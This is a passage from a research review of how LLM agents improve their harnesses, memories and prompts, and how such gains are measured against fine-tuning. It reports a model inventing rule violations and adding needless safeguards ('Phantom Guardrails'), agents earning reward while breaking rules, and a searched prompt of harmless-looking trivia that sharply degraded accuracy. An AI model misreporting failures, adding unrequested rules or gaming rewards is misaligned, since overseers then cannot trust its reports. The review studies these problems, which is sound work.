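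Zhang, Hu and colleagues report an average improvement over other methods of 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on financial ones. They used the same model for all three roles, so the gain can't come from a stronger model passing its knowledge to a weaker one. They argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with a short summary, because the models can pick out what is relevant themselves.

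In Memento, by contrast, one to four cases worked as well as 32. The two findings may be compatible, because a long list of distinct facts about an app is different from a large set of similar examples. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) suggests that the right length depends on the task. Its method, which also learns how to organize the notes, produced contexts of between 1,500 and 86,000 tokens. It reached a higher training accuracy than *Agentic Context Engineering* with about a fifth as many attempts, although training accuracy is weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

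Other systems give the model explicit ways to remove entries. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier ones, Mem0 and MemoryBank. Mem0 can add, update or delete an entry, or leave the store unchanged. In MemoryBank, entries fade over time unless they prove useful. *Textual Stochastic Gradient Descent*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also revises and deletes entries. Its name extends the comparison with gradients that Melcer and colleagues criticized. An entry deleted because one task went badly may not have caused the failure, and it may have been helping with other tasks.

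*FORGE* (2026) has a population of agents learn separately, then shares the best memory among them. This limits the damage from one agent's bad entries, because a memory that leads to poor results does not spread. But as in Agent-Pro's search over policies, the selected memory may have done best by luck, and every agent inherits any mistakes it contains. Agents that share the same memory may also stop trying different things.

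### Whether the model follows what it retrieves

Changing the scores worked better than adding the same information to the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest one reason is that models often overlook retrieved advice, or fail to follow it strictly, as the context grows.

But a model that follows advice readily is also more exposed to bad advice. If a lesson lists the reviews under Marketing but the shop has since moved them, such a model will go straight to Marketing and may waste more time than a model that checks first. Bad advice could also affect safety, as well as accuracy, if it makes a harmful request seem acceptable.

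JitRL changes the action scores directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following advice. The drawback is that a misleading case shifts the choice of action even if the model could have recognized it as irrelevant. When a lesson is placed in the context instead, a capable model may ignore it if it doesn't fit the current page.

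## How to tell whether an update improved the agent

Agent-Pro replays a lost game to test a new instruction, and the AgentOptimizer withdraws new functions if the training score falls. Both checks are reliable only if the score measures the right thing and changes because of the edit, not luck. Otherwise, an agent that updates itself many times can accumulate edits that do nothing or make it worse.

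### Where the feedback comes from

The agent that adds up supplier invoices could get feedback from five sources:

| Source | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic score | A program compares the total with a reference answer | The reference is wrong, or the program expects "1200" and rejects "1,200.00" |
| Environment's reward | The payment system accepts the invoice | It would have accepted a wrong total too |
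| User's rating | An accountant marks the answer as good | The accountant did not check the sum |
| Another model's judgement | A second model reads the conversation and approves | It sees only the agent's account of its work |
| Agent's own judgement | The agent rereads its work and finds no mistake | It misreads the date the same way again |

Programmatic scoring gives the same result every time, so repeated runs can't expose its mistakes. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its developers repaired 28 of them for version 2.1, some because the instructions did not match the tests. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the repaired version in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, but still counted an attempt as a failure if the remote computer crashed or a connection timed out. An agent that learns from such a failure may change its own instructions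 even though they were fine.

Rewards from the environment can depend on luck, as in poker, and can leave out things that matter. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, the reward depends on the final state of the database and on whether the replies contain certain required information, so an agent can earn it while breaking some of the company's rules.

Users can be wrong too, and models tend to defer to them. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that challenging a model's answers lowered its accuracy. An agent that turns every complaint into a lesson could therefore record a correct answer as an error.

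*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured the errors of a model that judges finished work. The agents handled orders and refunds in a simulated shop. The judge was the same model as the agent, and it read at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, without access to the shop's database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed attempts and 16 of 92 successful ones. Of the 130 attempts it accepted, 54 were failures, so an agent that saved all of them as good examples would store many bad ones. On airline tasks, the judge rejected the same share of failures but also seven of 17 successes. A judge with access to the database would presumably do better.

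### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside information. The models struggled, and their accuracy sometimes fell. Later research, reviewed in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), suggests that the main difficulty was finding the mistake.

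Models have improved greatly since then, but revision based only on their own judgement is still unreliable. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini the Terminal-Bench tasks without showing them any test results. With a single attempt, the models solved 68.2 per cent on average. With roughly five times the computation, they solved:

- 72.3 per cent when they made five separate attempts and chose the one they thought best
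- 69.3 per cent when they repeatedly revised one attempt
- 71.8 per cent when they rewrote the harness separately for each task
- 67.4 per cent when they rewrote one harness for all the tasks

GPT-5.4 did worst with the shared harness, falling from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent. Current models seem to judge their own work well enough to pick a good attempt but gain little from revising a bad one. However, the differences are small for 89 tasks with two runs each. GPT-5.4 mini solved 59.4 per cent of tasks with the original harness in this experiment and 56.9 per cent in another, with nothing changed.

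*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its agents revised themselves using records of earlier revisions, and nobody scored them on tasks during the search. On three benchmarks, the final agents still did better on average than the initial ones. This may be because an agent that edits code can run it and see the errors, a kind of outside feedback that a model checking its own reasoning lacks.

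A model can also report failures that did not happen. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave a model records in which every action was legal, along with a proposed safeguard against an error that never occurred. The right response was to change nothing, but under some conditions the model cited violations that were not in the records and added the safeguard. For single proposals, this happened only when the test combined a pattern that looked like a rule, an open-ended set of rules, and an instruction that assumed failures had occurred. The AgentOptimizer's prompt, which discourages the model from stopping without an edit, comes close to such an instruction.

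An edit meant to fix a failure that never existed will pass a test of whether the failure is gone. Edits that have no effect can also be accepted. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), Tian, Hu and colleagues describe a program that proposed and tested changes to an agent's harness. It accepted four edits that never ran, including one that relied on a missing file. The team now requires evidence that new code ran at least once before judging it.

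### How much scores vary by chance

The same agent can score very differently when it repeats a task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expenses task and 0.10 on another. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this variation, but not all. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent set-ups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The score for a single set-up could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that tool errors and slow or overloaded services also make results vary.

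Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise. If $A(x, \epsilon)$ is the agent's score on question $x$ in a run with random choices $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \text{Var}_x\bigl[E_\epsilon[A]\bigr] + E_x\bigl[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\bigr].$$

Data noise arises because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Prediction noise arises because the agent may answer the same question differently next time. Running the agent again on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

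Suppose an agent always solves the same 10 of 20 problems. It will score 50 per cent on every run, but its score might be different on 20 other problems. Another agent has an even chance of solving any problem, so its score changes from run to run and the choice of problems makes no difference. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 20} \approx 0.112$ in both cases, but averaging repeated runs would reduce it only for the second agent.

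### Why the best-scoring edit looks better than it is

If an agent tries several edits and keeps the one with the highest score, luck probably helped that edit win. Its score will therefore tend to be too high, even if the scores of all the edits are right on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Tian and colleagues give a limit on its size. Suppose there are $K$ candidate edits, and candidate $k$ has true performance $\mu_k$ and measured score $X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$. The errors $\varepsilon_k$ average zero, and $s$ describes how widely they spread. For errors that follow a normal distribution, $s$ is the standard deviation. If $k^\star$ is the candidate with the highest score, then

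$$E[X_{k^\star} - \mu_{k^\star}] \le s\sqrt{2 \ln K},$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The proof is short. The winner's error can't be greater than the largest of the $K$ errors, and a standard result says that the largest averages at most $s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$.

Tian and colleagues used travel-planning tasks with scores from 0 to 1. One run through their 48 development tasks had a standard deviation of 0.023, and their longest reported experiment on these tasks with full repeats tried 26 edits. If they had picked the best of the 26 after one run each, the limit would be

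$$0.023 \times \sqrt{2 \ln 26} \approx 0.023 \times 2.55 \approx 0.059.$$

Averaging four runs per candidate halves $s$ to 0.0115, which lowers the limit to about 0.029. The number of candidates matters much less than the noise. With 1,000 candidates and one run each, the limit would be about 0.085.

The true inflation is usually below the limit. If all 26 edits were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the winner's score after one run each would be about 0.046 too high on average. Tian and colleagues chose between only two edits at a time, with four runs for each, which should reduce the inflation further. Even so, in three rounds that they single out, the winners' scores fell from 0.316 to 0.282, from 0.327 to 0.288, and from 0.323 to 0.305 when the program measured them again.

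An inflated score also distorts later decisions. In an earlier experiment by the same team, one lucky result set the standard so high that the program rejected the next eight edits. The team now takes a new measurement after every accepted edit and compares the next candidates with the new score. AgentOptimizer's roll-back instead compares each update with the score that got the previous one accepted, so it remains open to this problem.

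In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the winner's curse in prompt searches, testing 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and search method. However, the reference gives nearly equal weight to all the shortlisted prompts, so the winner may have scored higher partly because it really was better. A second comparison is more informative. The winner scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower when they chose it on some of the questions and scored it on the rest than when they used the same questions for both.

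### When there are only 20 training problems

The AgentOptimizer's mathematics experiments used 20 training problems for each type. For an agent that solves half of them, $s$ is 0.112, and the limit for 26 candidates is

$$0.112 \times 2.55 \approx 0.29,$$

or 29 percentage points. With ten candidates, which is closer to the number the AgentOptimizer tried, it is still about 24 points.

This calculation includes both kinds of noise, because it estimates how far a score on 20 problems can be from the agent's success rate on all problems of that type. The 0.059 for the travel tasks includes only prediction noise on a fixed set of tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

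Choosing among edits would normally inflate the score by much less than 29 points, because every candidate faces the same 20 problems. An easy set raises all their scores together and does not help one candidate beat another. But the inflation can exceed the 29-point limit, because the formula assumes that each candidate's error averages zero. That assumption fails if the model reads the training problems and writes functions tailored to them.

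Zhang and colleagues, who built the AgentOptimizer, reported larger gains in training than in the test. Across the seven types of mathematics problem, the GPT-4+ agent gained an average of 7.1 percentage points in training and 4.5 in the test, and the ReAct agent gained 5.0 and 3.2. In algebra, the GPT-4+ agent gained ten points in training but solved one fewer test problem than before. The gap was much wider on the table questions, which had only ten training problems. There, the GPT-4+ agent's score rose from 30.0 to 66.7 per cent in training but by only five points in the test.

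### Held-out tasks and repeated runs

Held-out tasks guard against both the winner's curse and edits that help only on the training problems, as long as nobody uses those held-out tasks to choose between edits. Tian and colleagues split their 120 travel tasks before the first experiment, using 48 to make every decision and 72 only to report results.

Repeated runs then show whether a difference is larger than the prediction noise. On these tasks, Tian and colleagues consider a difference between two harnesses meaningful if it exceeds 0.07 with one run of each, 0.035 with four or 0.02 with 16. They also found that the same set-up's score could vary by up to 0.05 from one night to another, so the old and new versions should run at about the same time.

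Comparing the two versions task by task also helps, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Wang gives an example with 164 programming problems, of which the models solve about half. If the analysis treats the two scores as independent, they must differ by about 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces this to between two and four points.

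Wang and colleagues used held-out tasks to test Agentic Harness Engineering, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness. They divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for learning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for testing. Three models averaged 63.2 per cent on the test tasks with the original harness and the same with the new one.

They conclude that the method overfits. The result is consistent with that, but 34 tasks are too few to reliably detect a gain of several points. Even when they used all 89 tasks for both learning and testing, the new harness raised the success rate of a single attempt only from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent, so the edits may have done little on any of the tasks.

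In other studies from 2026, improvements did carry over. Tian and colleagues' harnesses also did better on the 72 held-out tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, warn that apparent self-improvement can come from fitting the benchmark, noise or needless complexity. Their method limits how the program proposes and selects edits. The resulting harnesses improved on held-out tasks and other benchmarks, and cost less to run than those from a search without the limits.

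### Comparing useful text with shuffled text

Adding anything to a prompt can change how a model behaves, so a higher score does not prove that the content of a new lesson helped. A study can check this by also testing the agent with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the lesson.

Zhang, Xu and Chen did this with plans for the simulated shop. One group of agents received a plan for its task, and another received the same number of words, taken from the shop's policy and shuffled. Across 265 matched pairs of attempts by four models, the agents with real plans succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.2 to 13.4. At the more usual 95 per cent level, the interval would probably just include zero. Agents given the shuffled text succeeded 1.9 points more often than agents given no added text, a difference that could easily be chance.

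The control is imperfect because a jumble of words, even at the right length, is much harder to read than a real plan. A readable plan for a different task would be a stricter comparison. The plans also came from a person rather than from an agent's experience, and there is no record of what that person knew about the correct solutions. The experiment therefore supports the use of such controls more than it supports any method of learning. For an experience memory, a suitable control would be lessons retrieved at random from the same store. If these help as much as lessons that match the task, matching adds nothing.

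### Spending the same computation on more attempts

A program that improves a harness runs the agent many times. Those runs could instead be used for more attempts at each task, so a sound study compares the two uses. Tian and colleagues list the lack of this comparison as a limitation of their work.

Wang and colleagues made it on Terminal-Bench, with a budget of five attempts per task. This time the agents could see the test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The average success rates for the three models were:

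| How the agent used its five attempts | Tasks solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts with the original harness | 82.0 |
| Each attempt revises the one before | 87.1 |
| Rewriting one harness for all tasks | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the harness separately for each task | 85.6 |

Both simple methods beat the shared harness, and repeated revision did best. A single attempt with the original harness solved 67.6 per cent, so most of the apparent benefit of rewriting the harness came from having five attempts.

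This trial of self-improvement was limited because the program tried only five versions of the harness, once per task, and the models already solved most of the tasks with only a command line. Comparing methods at equal budgets can also undervalue learning, because a better harness could help with many later tasks. Extra attempts also require some way to recognize the right answer. But these advantages matter only if the harness helps with later tasks, and in the held-out test it did not.

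The results were different in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Its score compares the agent's efficiency with people's. Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 actions per game. When the agent could rewrite its memory, skills and functions as it played, the average score on the 25 public games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude's score rose in 19 games, fell in four and stayed the same in two, so a few lucky games do not explain its gain. On five other games and simulations with a 12-hour limit, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

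Wang and colleagues suggest that harness changes help more in these games because the games are unfamiliar, leave a lot of room for improvement and give detailed feedback. Some of the most useful changes were functions, such as one that compares successive images of the game. The experiment shows that an agent can adapt during a long task, but each agent used its changed harness only in the game it was changed for, so the experiment did not test whether the functions would help in a game the agent had not played.

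## Comparison with fine-tuning

A developer who has access to a model's weights can improve the harness, fine-tune the model, or do both. Harness learning can replace fine-tuning for a particular job if four things are true:

1. The skill that the agent lacks can be put into words or code.
2. The harness gives the model the right text at the right time.
3. The model follows the text.
4. Learning and using the text costs less than training the weights and using the trained model.

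All four have to hold, since a good lesson is worthless if the harness never retrieves it or the model ignores it.

### Putting the skill into words

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared written instructions with reinforcement learning on the same model. GEPA is a program that improves prompts in a loop:

1. It picks one of the prompts it has found so far and runs the agent on a few training tasks.
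2. An evaluator returns a score and, where possible, some text, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the collection.

Besides the prompt with the best average score, GEPA keeps prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, and it more often develops those that lead on many. For example, it can develop one prompt that does well on questions about films and another that does well on questions about geography. On four tasks, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, compared with 54.9 when always continuing from the prompt with the best average.

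The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
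| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, its average lead is less than one point. HotpotQA and HoVer both require the agent to search for documents in several steps, and advice about searching is easy to write down. For example, one of GEPA's prompts includes the instruction to aim the second search at what the first one missed, such as the population of a whole region when the first search found only a parish. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, perhaps because skill at competition mathematics is harder to put into words, but its lead amounts to only about two of the test's 30 problems.

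GRPO may also have had too little training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and GRPO improved the score on HotpotQA by only one point. GEPA also received more information from each attempt, because its evaluator could return text while GRPO learned only from a number. This is an advantage of learning through language, but it means the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing prompts instead of weights.

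GEPA's complete searches used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO, a large reduction. The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer is misleading because it is based on only the 678 attempts GEPA had made on IFBench when it found its best prompt. Nobody could have known that prompt was the best until the search ended.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* also reports better results than fine-tuning, but it compares smaller fine-tuned models with a large frozen model that uses a list of lessons. The comparison is useful for choosing between those particular systems, though it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of model size.

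*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval and fine-tuning more closely by using the same experience for both, and the results favoured fine-tuning. The records contained attempts by Qwen3-8B and demonstrations by a stronger model. One version of the agent stayed frozen and retrieved these records. Another used them to train a LoRA adapter and then worked without retrieval. The full system combined both methods.

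| Benchmark | Frozen, with retrieval | Trained, no retrieval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (survival game) | 26.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 82.1 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA | 64.2 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| FinQA (questions about company finances) | 64.0 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

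The trained version did better on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.9 points, and the combined system did better still. However, the frozen version used retrieved examples of past work, and a prompt that GEPA had refined over thousands of attempts might have helped it more than those examples did. The two studies suggest that an agent can store much of what it learns as text, but that text and weights don't store exactly the same information.

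### Getting the right text to the model

The best way to present the same experience can vary by model. *S³Gym* (2026) is a benchmark of seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Tetris and Snake. An agent practises on one version of a game and is then tested on another, usually harder, version. It doesn't see the official score during practice, so it has to judge its own moves.

Seven commercial models tried two ways of using their practice. In one, the harness put the full history into the context. In the other, the model wrote a summary of strategies to keep, mistakes to avoid and things to try next. These are the average test scores of two of the models over the course of practice, with a different scale for each game:

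| Game | GPT-5.5, history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Minesweeper | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Tetris | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 44.0 | 33.5 | 44.7 | 43.9 |

In chess, GPT-5.5 did far better with the summary and Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better with the history, so a developer would have to test both. The summary may omit details that matter in a particular position or preserve a wrong judgement, while the history may be too long for a model to use well.

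Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model doesn't need to receive the lesson again, but it has problems of its own. In a separate experiment, *S³Gym* trained Qwen3-8B on its own practice games, keeping the moves the model had rated highly and removing or correcting those it had rated poorly. The model took the tests before training and at 19 points during it.

Training clearly helped in Trust Evolution, a short game against opponents with different strategies. The score started at zero, was above zero in 18 of the 19 later tests and peaked at 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, the score fell from 23 to 6 at the first test and stayed there in every later test, which suggests that the model had settled into one poor way of playing. The model scored zero throughout in Minesweeper, Tetris and the number game Nullify, and improved only slightly or temporarily in chess and Snake.

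None of the seven commercial models was trained this way, and Qwen3-8B was not tested with histories and summaries, so the benchmark can't show which method is better for any one model. It does show that training a model's weights on a game can worsen its performance on that same game, perhaps because the model misjudged its own moves or because the training version differed too much from the test.

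### Whether the model follows the text

In their travel-planning experiments, Tian and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K3, propose changes to the harness of two small models. For Qwen3.5-9B, Kimi K3 wrote three new tools that the agent never called, so the program rejected them. It accepted only edits to a file of written lessons. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B did use its new tools, and removing them later lowered its score on held-out tasks by 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale.

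A model may also lack the ability to carry out good instructions. Three other small models, MiniCPM5-2B, Spark-X2.5-4B and Ministral-3-8B, showed no measurable gain from five rounds of harness changes. Before the changes, the plans they submitted scored only 0.13 to 0.17 on average. MiniCPM5-2B increased the share of attempts in which it submitted a plan from 61 to 71 per cent, but the extra plans were too poor to raise its overall score.

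This matches the results with Agent-Pro, where the weakest model improved the least at poker. If a model plans badly, the developer may need to train it or use a better one.

### Which failures each method fixes

Tian and colleagues went on to test harness changes and weight training on the same models and tasks. Their agents look up flights, hotels and attractions and then submit a travel plan. An attempt counts as healthy if its plan scores at least 0.5. For every other attempt, a checking program goes down this list and assigns the first class that fits:

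| Class | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At least half of the plan's factual claims have no support in what the agent looked up, or the agent finished with unresolved items |
| Harness friction | The harness itself got in the way, for example by blocking ten or more tool calls |
| Execution control | The agent made the same call three or more times, used at least 90 per cent of its allowed steps, or was cut off |
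| Planning capacity | None of the above, which nearly always means that the agent submitted a poor plan |

They expected harness changes to fix harness friction and execution failures, and weight training to be necessary for planning failures.

With harness changes alone, the held-out score rose from 0.16 to 0.30 for the 4B model and from 0.32 to 0.44 for the 9B model. A missing plan scores zero, so the average score $S$ is the share of attempts that produce a plan, $r$, times the average score of those plans, $\bar{q}$:

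$$S = r\,\bar{q}.$$

On the development tasks, the 4B model's $r$ rose from 0.59 to 0.88 and its $\bar{q}$ from 0.266 to 0.332. The extra plans account for 0.077 of the total gain of about 0.136, and the higher average accounts for 0.058. The higher average doesn't mean the model became a much better planner, because on tasks where it submitted a plan both with the full harness and with no harness components, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

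Execution failures fell from 64 to 37 per cent of the 4B model's attempts, while planning failures rose from 10 to 28 per cent. Part of this rise comes from the order of the list of failure types. An agent that loops and would also have written a bad plan counts as an execution failure. Once the harness stops the loop, the bad plan counts as a planning failure.

The 9B model almost always submitted a plan from the start. Harness changes reduced its execution failures from 39 to 17 per cent and improved its plans, but planning failures stayed at about a quarter of attempts. Evidence failures rose from 5 to 18 per cent, so the new lessons also seem to have done some harm.

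Tian and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on the models' own best attempts under the improved harness. The training data consisted of just 82 attempts for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B model. They tried two kinds of adapter and chose the better one for each model on the development tasks. The held-out scores were:

| Version | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, original harness | 0.164 | 0.323 |
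| Original weights, improved harness | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| LoRA, original harness | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| LoRA, improved harness | 0.379 | 0.449 |

For both models, LoRA with the original harness did about as well as the improved harness with the original weights. Combining them helped only the 4B model. Its gain from adding LoRA to the improved harness was 0.082 on the held-out tasks but 0.041 on the development tasks. The smaller figure may be more reliable because its runs are from the same night, while the held-out comparison uses two runs of the untrained model from two nights earlier.

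These results show that a model can keep much of the benefit of an improved harness after the harness is removed. They are not evidence that LoRA could have replaced the work on the harness, because LoRA learned from attempts that the improved harness produced.

The size of the 9B model's gains is also uncertain. With its original weights and harness, it scored 0.323 on the held-out tasks in this comparison but 0.370 and 0.379 on other nights. On the night it scored 0.379, the model with LoRA scored 0.426, a gain of 0.047 rather than the 0.131 in this comparison.

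As a control in that night's test, Tian and colleagues trained another adapter on the same 9B data but shuffled the model's outputs, so that each input came with the answer to a different one. The resulting agent scored 0.152, far below the untrained model, and took 52 to 65 turns per attempt instead of 19. The real adapter's gain therefore can't come from training on just any text in the right format. But this control is easy to beat, since mismatched answers teach the model to respond wrongly. Training on the agent's unsuccessful attempts, with inputs and outputs correctly matched, would have tested more strictly whether the successful ones taught it something.

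The LoRA adapters reduced different kinds of failure in the two models. On held-out tasks, LoRA reduced the 4B model's execution failures from 65 to 45 per cent, much as the harness had, but did not reduce its planning failures. For the 9B model, it cut planning failures from 28 to 5 per cent and raised the share of healthy attempts from 28 to 53 per cent. This is probably because the 4B model mainly learned to finish from its successful attempts, while the 9B model could already finish and learned more about planning. Full fine-tuning on about 200 attempts per model scored roughly 0.04 higher than LoRA on the same data.

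Tian and colleagues recommend working on the harness if an agent often loops or fails to finish, and training the weights if it finishes but does poor work. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a preprint and rests mainly on two small models and one kind of task. The paper also doesn't prove that text can't fix planning failures. Kimi K3 never received a summary of which requirements the plans had failed, so it had little chance of writing lessons about them. When the researchers first tried providing this information, using Gemma 4 12B instead, they saw no clear gain.

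### A different result on websites

The same procedure had a different outcome on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena with 165 tasks. After 13 rounds of harness changes, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on 117 test tasks rose from 25.6 to 34.4 per cent. It gave an answer in 77 per cent of attempts, up from 49 per cent, but its answers were no more accurate than before.

Tian and colleagues then trained the model on 157 successful attempts under the improved harness. The trained versions scored 32.7 and 33.1 per cent with the improved harness, and 21.6 and 23.1 per cent with the original one. All four scores are within the margin of error of the untrained model's scores, so the training had no measurable benefit.

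They attribute this to the most useful change, which let the model see the two most recent web pages instead of one. That change accounted for 12 percentage points of improvement on the development tasks. Training can teach a model to write or act differently, but it can't supply a page that the harness has removed. The travel-planning edits mainly changed what the model did, which LoRA could imitate.

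This plausibly explains why the trained model did badly with the original harness, but it doesn't explain why training also failed to help with the improved harness, where the model could see both pages. The 157 attempts covered only 35 tasks, which may have been too few or too similar.

### What each method costs

Harness learning sometimes needs more attempts than fine-tuning. For the 4B travel agent, testing 26 candidate edits four times each on 48 tasks took 4,992 attempts, while collecting the data for LoRA took 384. The LoRA data depended on the earlier work, but fine-tuning on good examples can still need very little data. Reinforcement learning usually needs much more, such as the 24,000 attempts for GRPO.

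GEPA used most of its attempts on validation, to choose between prompts. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks to reach its best results. A smaller validation set would require fewer attempts but make GEPA more likely to choose a prompt that scored well by chance.

Fine-tuning can save money later, because the model no longer has to process the lessons at every call. On ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues' frozen agent with retrieval processed 81,240 tokens per task, while the trained agent without retrieval processed 35,760. Part of the saving came from the trained agent making fewer calls to the model, 22.6 instead of 29.5.

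If learning costs $C_h$ for the harness and $C_w$ for the weights, and each later task costs $c_h$ and $c_w$, then fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C_w - C_h}{c_h - c_w}$$

tasks, provided that it costs more at first and less per task. Suppose that input costs $0.10 per million tokens and that fine-tuning costs $200 more than harness learning. The trained ALFWorld agent saves 45,480 tokens, or about half a cent, per task, so it would take about 44,000 tasks to recover the $200. A company that handles a million similar requests a month should probably consider fine-tuning, but a small office with a few hundred invoices has little to gain from it on cost alone.

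This calculation leaves out the cost of hosting a customized model. Using fewer tokens also doesn't always make an agent faster. On ALFWorld, the trained agent took 60.5 seconds per task and the frozen one took 43.8. On WebQuestions, the trained agent was faster, at 0.86 seconds against 1.67.

### Changing models and correcting mistakes

GEPA works on models whose weights are not available. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score on the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, and it scored 62.0, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over to a different and stronger model.

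A LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained for. This is a drawback because developers often replace models, although they can reuse the training data on the new one. Prompts don't always transfer well between models either, as Shah and Kathrotia's warning about harnesses suggests.

Both methods can make an agent lose what it already knew. Fine-tuning can overwrite useful behaviour, as probably happened in Plants vs. Zombies, and a careless rewrite of an agent's notes can delete them. One safeguard for fine-tuning is to use an adapter only where it helps. Yang and colleagues test their adapter separately for each skill, and scores fell by 1.1 to 3.0 points when they removed this check.

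A developer can delete a single bad lesson from a harness. Removing a LoRA adapter to undo a bad lesson restores the original model, but it also removes everything else the adapter learned. Yang and colleagues point out that deleting a record from an agent's memory does not erase what the weights have learned from it. This could be a serious problem if a customer asks a company to delete their data.

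Text is easier to inspect than weights, but reading a prompt doesn't always reveal its effects. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that made a model worse without contradicting the task. One of the prompts they found added trivia, including that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. A human reviewer would probably have found the prompt odd but harmless. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

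### Training a model to write better instructions

Some methods train weights to improve harness learning. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the actor, attempts tasks and stays frozen. The other, the reflector, is trained to read the actor's attempts and write new instructions for it.

During training, the reflector sees the actor's attempts at three or five tasks and writes eight versions of the instructions. The actor repeats the same tasks with each version, and its average success is that version's reward. GRPO then makes the reflector more likely to write instructions like the successful ones.

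The reflector could do well by memorizing good instructions for the training tasks, so Shalev and colleagues tested it on new types of task. For example, it had trained on household tasks that involved heating and cleaning objects, and one of the tests was to cool them. In each test, it revised the instructions ten times, seeing a new set of attempts each time. The table gives the actor's success rate with the best of the ten versions when the reflector saw three attempts at a time:

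| New type of task | Starting instructions | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 13.3 | 42.4 | 49.2 |
| Find two objects and put them away | 27.7 | 34.6 | 42.5 |

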